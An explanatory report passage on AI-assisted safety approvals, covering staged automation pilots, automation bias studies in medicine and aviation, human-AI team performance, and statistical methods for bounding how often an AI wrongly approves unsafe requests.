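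The numerical targets are not very demanding. Nolla says clinicians already agreed with more than 96 percent of its AI's recommendations in real cases, so the AI started above the agreement target. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 percent. After 500 patients without one, it could be as high as 0.6 percent.

Reviewing decisions afterwards makes sense for an acne cream, because a patient can stop using it if the physician objects, but less sense for a welding permit, because the tank may explode before anyone reviews the decision. A concession for a bracket falls in between, because an engineer can withdraw it cheaply while the bracket is in a warehouse, but not once it is on an aircraft in service.

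### AI agents on both sides of a nuclear application

A more ambitious proposal would automate much of the exchange between a nuclear regulator and its applicants. Reviewers may ask thousands of formal questions about a new reactor design, and each round typically takes 60 to 90 days. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the regulator's AI agent question the applicant's agent directly, which would answer from the company's files. A shared computer system would log every message in a record that nobody could secretly alter, and each side's files would stay private.

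An agent could draft binding documents, such as a formal request for information or a safety evaluation, but a named official would still have to sign them before they took effect (level 5). Routine questions would be handled at a higher level of automation, because the regulator's agent could accept an answer and close the question by itself. Officials could read the messages and step in at any time, but they would save little labour if they read them all. Whoever signed the final safety evaluation would therefore be relying on many small judgements that no person had made.

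Dave and colleagues demonstrated the idea in a mock review of fault-detection software, using agents they had built for both sides. The regulator's agent asked about the false-alarm rate and how quickly the software would detect faults, and it got satisfactory answers in under two minutes. When it asked how the software had performed in validation tests, the applicant's agent replied that the test reports were incomplete and had not had an independent quality review. The regulator's agent then drafted a formal request, subject to a person's approval. The demonstration shows that the exchange can work as designed, but not how often the regulator's agent would accept a wrong answer.

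The paper projects that the protocol would cut the cost of a review from $89 million to between $21 million and $44 million, and the time from 42 months to 15. These figures depend on the researchers' own estimates of how much labour AI could replace. In their middle scenario, AI replaces 72 percent of the labour on complex questions if the two sides' agents communicate directly. If each side uses AI only internally, it replaces 40 percent of the internal labour on those questions and none of the rest. Part of the protocol's projected advantage is therefore assumed. The model also assigns no cost to wrongful approvals.

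Complex and novel questions account for 96 percent of the projected savings in the paper's middle scenario. Answering one might require recalculating how a reactor's coolant would behave during a sudden change in conditions, which is far harder than looking up a false-alarm rate. By the paper's figures, routine and standard questions make up 36 percent of all questions but only about 3.5 percent of the baseline cost.

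### Raising the level in stages

The main argument for starting at a low level of automation is that an organisation can collect evidence about a system while people can still catch its errors. The Utah Department of Commerce makes this case in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). In the pilot's first phase, physicians approve every renewal, and reviewers assess the risk in each case where the physician and the AI disagree. The AI must prove consistently safe before the next phase begins, and the state can change or cancel the pilot. The nuclear utility in EPRI's survey that began with recommendations alone was similarly cautious.

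Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately because they worried that the AI would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight. State officials refused, partly because a physician was still reviewing every refill. That is a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it doesn't apply to the later phases, in which the AI issues renewals before any physician sees them.

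Good results on easy requests are also weak evidence of good results on hard ones. Suppose 90 percent of requests are easy, and a system gets 99 percent of those right but only 60 percent of the hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 60 = 95.1 percent, enough to pass a 95 percent target even though it is wrong on four hard requests in ten. A trial of 100 requests would include only about ten hard ones, so even a separate score for those would be very rough.

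Evidence from an early stage therefore supports giving a system more autonomy on the same kind of case much better than it supports giving it harder cases. Nolla's pilot, as planned, mostly increases autonomy, because it covers the same range of acne throughout. Doctronic hopes to add harder cases as well. It left injectable drugs off its list for safety, and Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company would like to add medicines once the system has proved safe. Success with tablets would be weak evidence that the AI can handle injections.

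One solution is to start again at the lowest stage for each new kind of case. Doctronic's pilot does something similar. According to Nonalgorithmic, its physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the AI sends anything, and the next 1,000 afterwards. This approach suits common requests better than rare ones. A manufacturer that receives 20 concession requests a year for a type of critical part would need more than 12 years to review 250. By then it would probably have replaced the software several times, so the early results would be weak evidence of how the current version performs. For parts like these, engineers may have to keep making every decision themselves.

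## How advice changes the approver's decision

Even when engineers make every decision themselves, an AI recommendation can change what they decide. It helps when it corrects an engineer's mistake and does harm when it leads an engineer to give up a sound judgement.

Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), uses the common definition of *appropriate reliance* as accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. *Overreliance* is accepting a wrong recommendation, and *underreliance* is rejecting a correct one.

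Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. In a *commission error*, a person follows wrong advice. A supervisor might approve welding on a tank because the software recommends it, despite having seen residue inside. In an *omission error*, a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. The same supervisor might forget to ask for a gas test because the software did not list it as missing.

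Judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right can be unfair. If a system is right about a certain kind of flaw 999 times in 1,000, an engineer who follows it the one time it is wrong has made a mistake, but the policy of following it may have been sensible. Zhang reports that Fok and Weld therefore propose calling reliance appropriate when the AI could be expected to do better than the person on that decision. This definition is hard to apply to approvals because few organisations know how often the AI or the approver is right.

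### Why a second check may add little

An engineer and an AI system that each miss 10 percent of unsafe requests will together miss only 1 percent if either can block an approval and their errors are independent, as with the applicant's and reviewer's gap checkers.

Now suppose the engineer sees the system's recommendation and has the final say. The system wrongly recommends approving 100 of 1,000 unsafe requests. The engineer approves half of these, perhaps because the flaw is hard for anyone to see, or because the engineer looks less closely after seeing the recommendation. The system warns about the other 900, but the engineer dismisses 5 percent of the warnings. So 50 + 45 = 95 unsafe requests get through, or 9.5 percent. That is almost ten times as many as with independent checks, and only slightly fewer than the engineer or the system would miss alone.

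In general, the share that gets through is

*M* = *ma* + (1 − *m*)*d*,

where *m* is the share of unsafe requests the system misses, *a* is the share of those that the engineer also misses, and *d* is the share of correct warnings the engineer dismisses. The engineer improves on the system alone only if *d* is below *m*(1 − *a*)/(1 − *m*), which is 5.6 percent in this example.

A better system makes that limit stricter. If the system misses only 2 percent of unsafe requests and the engineer behaves as before, 5.9 percent get through, almost three times as many as the system alone would miss. To let fewer through than the system alone, the engineer would have to dismiss less than about 1 percent of correct warnings.

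The manufacturer could forbid engineers from overriding warnings, which would cut the first figure from 9.5 to 5 percent. But every false alarm would then block a safe request. If the engineer and the system each wrongly object to 5 percent of safe requests, independently of each other, the manufacturer would refuse 9.75 percent of them, because either objection blocks approval. As a compromise, it could require a second engineer to agree before anyone dismisses a warning.

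### People with AI compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, corrected for small samples. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23). When the task was to choose from a fixed set of options, as an approver chooses a disposition, the gap in that second comparison was slightly larger (*g* = −0.27).

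People working with the AI did better than either alone when people were better at the task (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks, people were right 55 percent of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. In identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

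Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. They found the same pattern in 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each step, and results varied widely between experiments.

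People and AI together tended to do better when they handled different parts of a task. In a concession, the software might look up past cases and check the measurements while the engineer judges what a failure would lead to. This is a correlation, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

The experiments don't show that a manufacturer should take its engineers out of the process. The experimenters knew the right answers, so they could tell whether the person or the AI had done better. A manufacturer usually can't, because it doesn't learn what would have happened if it had approved the requests it refused. The pooled scores also don't separate wrongful approvals from wrongful refusals, and wrongful approvals are usually far worse.

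### Following wrong advice

The best-known measurement of automation bias in medicine comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

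| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The study compared correct and incorrect suggestions, so it does not show how these radiologists would have done without a suggestion.

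*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the system was simulated and warns against applying the figures directly to practice. Average accuracy also depends on how often the system is wrong. If 30 percent of suggestions were wrong, the very experienced group would average about 71 percent correct. If only 1 percent were wrong and the radiologists reacted in the same way, the average would be 82 percent. But they might react differently, because people who rarely see an error have less reason to look for one.

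Experience gave more protection against wrong AI advice in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 scans with and without AI. When the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable 23 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the same scans without the AI. Very experienced readers did so 63 percent of the time both with and without it. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, and the errors were false alarms, which would lead to wrongful refusals in an approval process.

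Language models can have a similar effect on doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025. All 44 participants had taken a 20-hour course that included this training. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could use or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

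Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9 percent for their reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases where its advice had no errors, it scored about 62 percent on the three where it did. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

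Doctors in these experiments start from symptoms or a scan and look for the cause, whereas an approver starts from a proposal that somebody wants accepted. A recommendation to approve agrees with the application, so it may give the approver even less reason to look further. But an approver can often ask for another measurement, which is impossible with a written case.

### Ignoring good advice

Ignoring good advice gets less attention than following bad advice, but it can do more harm. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, an assistant that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. CORA is therefore one of the closest parallels to software that retrieves precedents. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw CORA's answers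 and sources, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

In the study, when physicians were wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer in 110 of 171 cases (64 percent) and ignored its good advice in the other 61. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 31 of 48 cases (65 percent) and gave in to its bad advice in the other 17.

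By the same counts, CORA's own answers were right for 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5 percent). The physicians would have made fewer errors if they had always agreed with it. Always agreeing might still be the wrong policy in an approval process, because 17 wrongful approvals could do far more harm than 61 wrongful refusals.

Good advice can also fail to help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself.

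Experts seem particularly likely to neglect advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more easily misled by wrong advice. It also notes that physicians often never learn how their diagnoses turned out, which makes it hard to tell whose advice to trust. Engineers who approve concessions have the same problem.

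The value of advice also depends on what the person already knows. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. A system that is very useful to new engineers may help senior engineers little, so a manufacturer that tests it only on new engineers would overestimate its benefit.

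### Breast screening with real patients

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested AI on real patients instead of written cases. Researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or the usual process, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

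*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, since the data fit anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers with AI to 18 percent more, but the result met the trial's requirement that AI be no more than 20 percent worse. Screening found 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it, and correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer in both groups. Radiologists also had 44 percent less reading to do with AI.

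These results are compatible with those of Dratsch and colleagues. Their experiment measured what happens when the AI is wrong, while MASAI measured the overall effect of a real system, including when it was right. Some radiologists in MASAI may well have followed wrong scores or markings, but the gains outweighed any such losses.

The MASAI results are encouraging for tools that sort requests by risk, such as the one in the earlier example of 60 permit requests. But at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, whereas the supervisor in that example had only two minutes for each low-ranked request. Screening also produces thousands of similar images, and it becomes fairly clear within two years which women had cancer. A manufacturer with 20 unusual concessions a year could not run such a trial.

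### Deciding before seeing the advice

Approvers who must record a provisional decision before they see the recommendation have to study the request first. Some experimenters have tried this, and others have delayed the advice. Zhang's review concludes that both methods can reduce overreliance, but that people dislike them.

Approvers who decide before seeing the advice can still be led to abandon correct answers. Every physician in the CORA study answered first, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that used AI as either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements led to better diagnoses than conventional resources, but the trial did not show that doctors working with the AI did better than the AI alone.

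An approver who makes a full decision before seeing the software's advice saves little time. A manufacturer could require this only for critical parts and a random sample of the rest. Random selection matters because, if the software's ratings determined which other requests were included, a dangerous request rated as safe would be left out.

### Giving the recommendation late

Software can also help with the earlier steps of a decision and give its recommendation only at the end. Zhang tested this with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. Each pilot had to choose another airport after a problem such as a medical emergency on board. All the pilots had a table of nearby airports. One group had only the table, one also received recommendations, one received continuous hints about problems at each airport, and one received both hints and recommendations.

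In one scenario, the software rated Hanover as the best choice because it did not account for heavy traffic there. Significantly more pilots chose Hanover with recommendations alone than with the plain table. Pilots who received hints, with or without a recommendation, chose Hanover less often than those who received only recommendations, but more often than those with the plain table.

Pilots given only recommendations decided no faster than pilots given only hints, because the first group spent the time they saved checking the recommendation. In another scenario, pilots given both were faster. The hints had helped them plan before the emergency, and the recommendation then confirmed their plan.

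Each group had about eight pilots, so the differences between groups are rough estimates. Still, pilots resemble approvers more than most participants in such experiments do, because they have formal authority over a safety decision and must combine information from many sources. For a misdrilled bracket, software built on this principle would show the engineer the distance from the hole to the edge, the load on that area and any missing measurements during the work. It would offer a disposition only after the engineer had one in mind.

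### Showing reasons and sources

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help, though they should make it easier for an approver to spot bad advice. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Their 2026 analysis links explanations to larger gains over people working alone, but it cannot show that the explanations caused those gains.

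In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI. A diagnosis with little or no explanation raised it by 5.0 points and a ranked list of five possible diagnoses by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

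Part of the benefit of the step-by-step format may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75 percent when it gave only a diagnosis. An analysis that adjusted for this difference still favoured the step-by-step format, but the format had no significant effect in the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format.

The step-by-step reasoning also did not clearly help radiologists reject bad advice. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, they followed the advice about 30 percent of the time with the reasoning and about 31 percent with the diagnosis alone. They followed the ranked list's top suggestion 80 percent of the time. This result suggests that a list of dispositions in order of probability could mislead an engineer more than a single recommendation would.

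Simple explanations can do harm. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in writing. Their choices became less accurate when they received a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation.

Citations to real documents can also mislead. The physicians who used CORA judged whether each source supported its answer. When CORA was right and they had been wrong, they adopted its answer 77 percent of the time if they thought a source supported it and 34 percent if they did not. When CORA was wrong and they had been right, they kept their own answer 92 percent of the time if they thought no source supported CORA's answer, but only 35 percent of the time (8 of 23) if they thought one did. The citations were not randomly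 assigned, so the questions with misleading sources may have been harder. But an engineer could make the same mistake with a real, correctly quoted concession that was granted for a bracket carrying half the load of the one under review.

Whether an explanation helps may depend on whether the reader can check it. Zhang cites work showing that explanations reduce overreliance when they make a recommendation easier to verify. In Zhang's online experiment, 200 people guessed professions from short biographies with an AI's help, and highlighting the words behind each of the AI's guesses reduced overreliance on easy cases but not on hard ones. An engineer can check "the hole is 11 mm from the edge and the manual requires 10" against a drawing in a minute, but has nothing to measure if the explanation is "similar parts have performed well".

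In *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork*, Cabour, Morales-Forero and colleagues (2021) propose that designers study people at work to find out what explanations they need, and use aircraft maintenance as their example. They did not test whether the resulting explanations lead to better decisions.

### Showing uncertainty

If the software displays a confidence level, approvers can concentrate on the doubtful cases. According to Zhang's review, showing a model's uncertainty has repeatedly helped people judge when to rely on it, although models often give wrong answers with high confidence. In the experiments pooled in 2024, displaying confidence did not significantly affect performance.

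A newer trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, had a more positive result. In it, 72 doctors trained in AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. The advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, along with a score and a traffic light showing how accurate the advice for each case was likely to be. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

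The doctors received both aids together, so it is unclear from the trial which one helped. The traffic light averaged ratings from three language models of different families, so it did not reflect ChatGPT's uncertainty alone. Other models may easily spot a planted error but could be much worse at spotting a natural one, which may come from a gap in training data that they all share.

A warning light for approvals would need testing on the errors the system really makes. If it stayed green for a dangerous bracket, the engineer might check the part less carefully than with no light at all.

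### Planting faulty cases

An organisation can measure its approvers' reliance on advice as the experimenters did, by occasionally putting a request that has a known dangerous flaw into the queue with a recommendation to approve it. The share of these requests that approvers accept is an estimate of *a*, which was 50 percent in the worked example. Planting correct warnings would give an estimate of *d* in the same way.

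Estimating how often engineers catch planted flaws takes many cases. If they catch 57 of 60, the true rate could plausibly be between 86 and 99 percent. The planted flaws also have to resemble the ones the software would really miss, or the estimate will be too high.

It is less certain that planting faults makes approvers more careful. Knowing that any recommendation might be a test could keep them alert, but they might also learn to recognise the tests. The medical trials planted errors to measure overreliance, not to reduce it. Someone would also have to make sure that a wrongly approved test never led to a real job or a delivered part, and keep the test cases out of the archive that developers use for training.

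### Time, authority and pressure

Changing how advice is presented will not help approvers who are not free to reject it. The EDPS paper describes a profiling system that Poland's employment service used from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups, which determined how much support they got. Advisers could override the software, but many had too much work and little guidance on when to do so, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A permit supervisor with 60 requests in a shift might be in much the same position.

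Approvers may also prefer whichever advice suits their employer. EDPS reports on experiments in which 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending made decisions, some of them with recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce discrimination or from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests first. Lending decisions are approvals, though not about safety. An engineer whose employer needs a part delivered today might likewise accept a recommendation to use it more readily than one to scrap it.

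Fear of blame can also discourage overrides, because an approver who rejects advice that later proves right has to explain the rejection. An organisation could reduce this pressure by asking approvers to give reasons for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting one.

### Loss of skill

Approvers who rely on a system for years may become worse at judging requests without it. In the worked example, the engineer missed half of the unsafe requests that the system missed. If a lack of practice raised that share to 70 percent, the proportion of all unsafe requests approved would rise from 9.5 to 11.5 percent, which is more than the system would miss alone.

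When people pay less attention, they can appear to have lost skill. Zhang asked 47 people to do 50 of the biography tasks with an AI's help, either in one sitting or in ten short sessions with breaks of at least an hour. In both groups, people agreed with the AI more, overrelied on it more and spent less time on each decision as they went on. They may still have been able to do the task unaided but stopped trying. Taking the advice away for a while would help to distinguish inattention from lost skill, because attention can return at once while a lost skill takes time to relearn.

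Experiments that last an hour cannot detect a loss of skill that takes months, and Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their 2026 results do not show how working with AI affects skill. Comparing approvers' unaided decisions before and after a system is introduced could also mislead. If the software takes over the easy requests, people are left with harder ones, and their error rate will rise even if their skill stays the same. A fairer test would compare engineers who will use the system with similar engineers who won't, giving both groups the same set of cases with known answers before the system is introduced and again a year later.

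Newcomers could be more at risk than experienced staff, because they may never acquire the skill. But advice also tends to help newcomers most, which is a reason not to withhold it. New engineers could use the system but decide a regular share of requests without it, with a senior colleague checking those decisions before any part leaves the factory.

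## Testing whether the recommendations are right

To know how far to trust a system, an approver needs evidence of how often it is wrong. Tests can support three claims, each of which requires a different kind of data.

| Claim | Data needed |
|---|---|
| The system agrees with approvers | Its recommendations, and decisions that approvers made on the same requests without seeing them |
| Its recommendations are correct | Requests whose safety somebody has established independently of the approver's decision |
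| Decisions made with it are safer | Decisions with and without the system on similar requests, and independent evidence of which requests were safe |

Agreement with the human approvers is the easiest to test because the archive already contains their decisions. But a system that always agrees with them also repeats all their mistakes.

Testing whether recommendations are correct requires finding out which requests were safe. *High Time for Pathology AI* suggests three ways to establish the correct diagnosis for a tissue sample: a consensus of experts, extra laboratory tests and, where available, the patient's later outcome. For a bracket, the equivalents would be a panel of engineers, a load test and a service record.

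Correct recommendations may not make decisions safer, since engineers can ignore them or stop looking for problems themselves. *AI as an intervention* argues that developers should judge medical AI as they would a treatment, by whether patients do better. For approvals, that means comparing the number of wrongful approvals and refusals with and without the system.

### Why average accuracy hides wrongful approvals

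Suppose that 20 of 1,000 requests are not acceptably safe. System A recommends refusing all 20, but also 40 safe ones, so it is 96 percent accurate. System B recommends approving every safe request and 15 of the 20 unsafe ones, so it is 98.5 percent accurate. B scores higher even though it recommends approving three-quarters of the unsafe requests.

Testers should report both the share of unsafe requests that the system recommends approving and the share of safe requests that it recommends refusing. The first is hard to estimate because unsafe requests are rare. A random sample of 300 requests would contain only about six, and a system that caught all six could still be missing up to 39 percent of all unsafe requests.

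### The rule of three

If a test finds no wrongful approvals, the true rate may still be above zero. (Here, wrongful approvals include recommendations to approve unsafe requests.) Let *p* be the share of requests that the system wrongly approves. The chance of seeing no wrongful approvals in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

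(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting operations with no deaths or complications. The rule works well for more than about 30 cases. The last column of the table shows how long a site that decides 300 requests a year would take to collect the cases.

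| Cases with no wrongful approval | 95% upper bound on the rate | Time at 300 requests a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 4 months |
| 300 | 1% | 1 year |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 100 years |

After 300 cases with no wrongful approvals, the true rate could be zero, 1 in 1,000 or nearly 1 in 100, so the bound is not an estimate of the rate. A single wrongful approval in those 300 cases would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent.

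A 95 percent bound can also be wrong. If 20 companies each tested a system with a true rate of 1 percent on 300 cases, about one of them would probably get a clean result by luck. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certificates for AI systems, says regulators and the law would have to accept explicitly that some certified systems may exceed the limit. Testers who want more confidence need more cases. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, give the general formula ln(1/α)/*n*, where α is 0.05 for 95 percent confidence and 0.01 for 99 percent. At 99 percent, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6.

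Nuclear engineers used this method to test the software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British power station. They ran 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim, at 99 percent confidence, that the software would fail in at most one in 1,000 emergencies. Littlewood and Wright calculate in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (1997) that 4,603 tests without a failure are enough to support this claim.

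Bishop and Povyakalo list the conditions that IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets for such a test. The test cases must have the same mix as real use, one test must not affect another, and testers must be able to recognise every failure. Reactor shutdown software largely meets these conditions. Every simulated emergency should cause a shutdown, so the right answer is obvious, and the software resets after each test.

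Approvals meet the conditions less well. Testers may have to break a bracket to learn whether it was safe. Requests also come in clusters. If 300 flawed brackets come from ten batches, and all the brackets in a batch have the same flaw, the test may provide little more evidence than ten cases, enough to show only that the error rate is below 26 percent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adds that a clean result may mean that the method of choosing test cases consistently misses the ones on which the software fails. If so, testing more cases chosen the same way would not help.

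### What a site with few cases can do

A site that decides 300 requests a year cannot realistically show that wrongful approvals are as rare as 1 in 10,000. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, even IEC 61508, which recommends statistical testing, acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. Fifty similar sites could together collect 30,000 cases in two years, but they would all have to use the same version of the AI and establish which requests were safe.

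Small tests can expose bad systems. If a system wrongly approves 5 percent of requests, a test of 60 random requests has a 95 percent chance of including at least one wrong approval.

A site can also learn more from each case by testing mainly on unsafe requests. If the system recommends refusing all 600 unsafe requests in a test, then by the rule of three it misses at most 0.5 percent of unsafe requests. If 2 percent of all requests are unsafe, the rate of wrongful approvals is at most 0.02 × 0.005, or 1 in 10,000. Reaching the same bound with a random sample of all requests would take 30,000 cases.

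This calculation requires a reliable figure for the share of requests that are unsafe, which testers cannot get from an archive of decisions alone. It also requires 600 unsafe requests that resemble the ones the site will receive. Few sites have that many, so testers may have to create most of them.

Where the evidence is still too weak, the site can limit what the system does. It might let the system recommend dispositions for common flaws in minor parts but only retrieve precedents for flaws in critical parts.

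### A sequence of tests

It makes sense to start with tests that cannot affect a real decision. Each later test costs more or carries more risk, but can reveal problems that the earlier ones miss.

Developers can test a model on later requests than those it was trained on, for example by training it on requests up to the end of 2024 and testing it on those from 2025. If they instead divided the archive at random, the training set could include a request for one bracket and the test set a request for an almost identical bracket from the same batch, and the model could score well by remembering the training example. A random split would also hide the effect of a change in the acceptance criterion. Developers of a language model need test cases from after its training data ends, because that data may include published records such as NRC safety evaluations.

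Language models can also give different answers to the same request. If a model wrongly approves a request in one run out of five, a single test run has an 80 percent chance of missing the error. Testers can run each request several times, but the extra runs do not count as extra cases in the rule of three.

Testing the system on old files mostly shows whether it agrees with approvers. The labels may be wrong, the files lack the outcomes of refused requests, and a year's files may contain no examples of the most dangerous flaw.

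**Cases with planted faults.** Testers can take a sound request and make it unsafe, for example by reducing a hole's edge distance from 11 mm to 8 mm when the manual requires at least 10 mm, or by deleting the gas test from a welding permit. They know the right answer because they created the fault. If the system recommends approving both the original and the altered request, it has missed the fault.

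These tests miss faults that nobody thought to plant. A failure also shows only that the system can fail, and *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that this does not show whether failures are rare enough.

The mix of planted faults also affects the result. Suppose a system wrongly approves 2 of 100 requests with misplaced holes and 20 of 100 with cracks, or 11 percent overall. If misplaced holes account for 90 percent of the unsafe requests in real use and cracks for the rest, the expected rate of wrong approvals is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 percent. If cracks account for 90 percent, it is 18.2 percent. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends re-weighting test results in this way, although re-weighting cannot make up for a kind of request that the test left out.

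In **shadow mode**, the system receives live requests, but approvers do not see its output. Hospitals call this a silent trial, and it can reveal problems that tests on old files miss. *The silent trial* describes a model that detects blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUC was 0.90 in development and 0.50 on live cases. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen infant with a blockage higher than one without, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

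The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of live cases. A concession system could fail in the same way if a supplier started sending measurements in inches or scanned its sketches differently.

When the system's recommendation differs from the engineer's decision, other engineers can investigate. But comparing the two won't reveal the error if both wrongly approve the same bracket, so testers also need to check a random sample of the requests where the recommendation and decision matched.

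Shadow mode cannot show how the AI's advice changes decisions, because approvers don't see it. Shadow-mode trials are also usually short. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, which covers hospital systems that predict when patients will get worse, found that they lasted 4.4 months on average. In that time, a site with 300 requests a year would see about 110. Even with no wrongful approvals among them, the true rate could still be as high as 2.7 percent. There is also little agreement on how to run these trials. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance for them in healthcare.

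To find out whether the system makes decisions safer, the organisation has to run a limited trial comparing approvers who have it with approvers who do not. It could choose at random which requests are handled with the system, but approvers may apply what they learn from its advice to later requests handled without it. Randomly assigning whole shifts or individual approvers reduces this problem, but the trial then needs more shifts or approvers.

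A trial that measures rare errors in real decisions would have to be very large. If the system cut wrongful approvals from 2 in 1,000 requests to 1 in 1,000, the trial would need about 23,500 requests in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. Even in the very large MASAI breast screening trial by Gommers and colleagues, the main result depended on only about 175 interval cancers.

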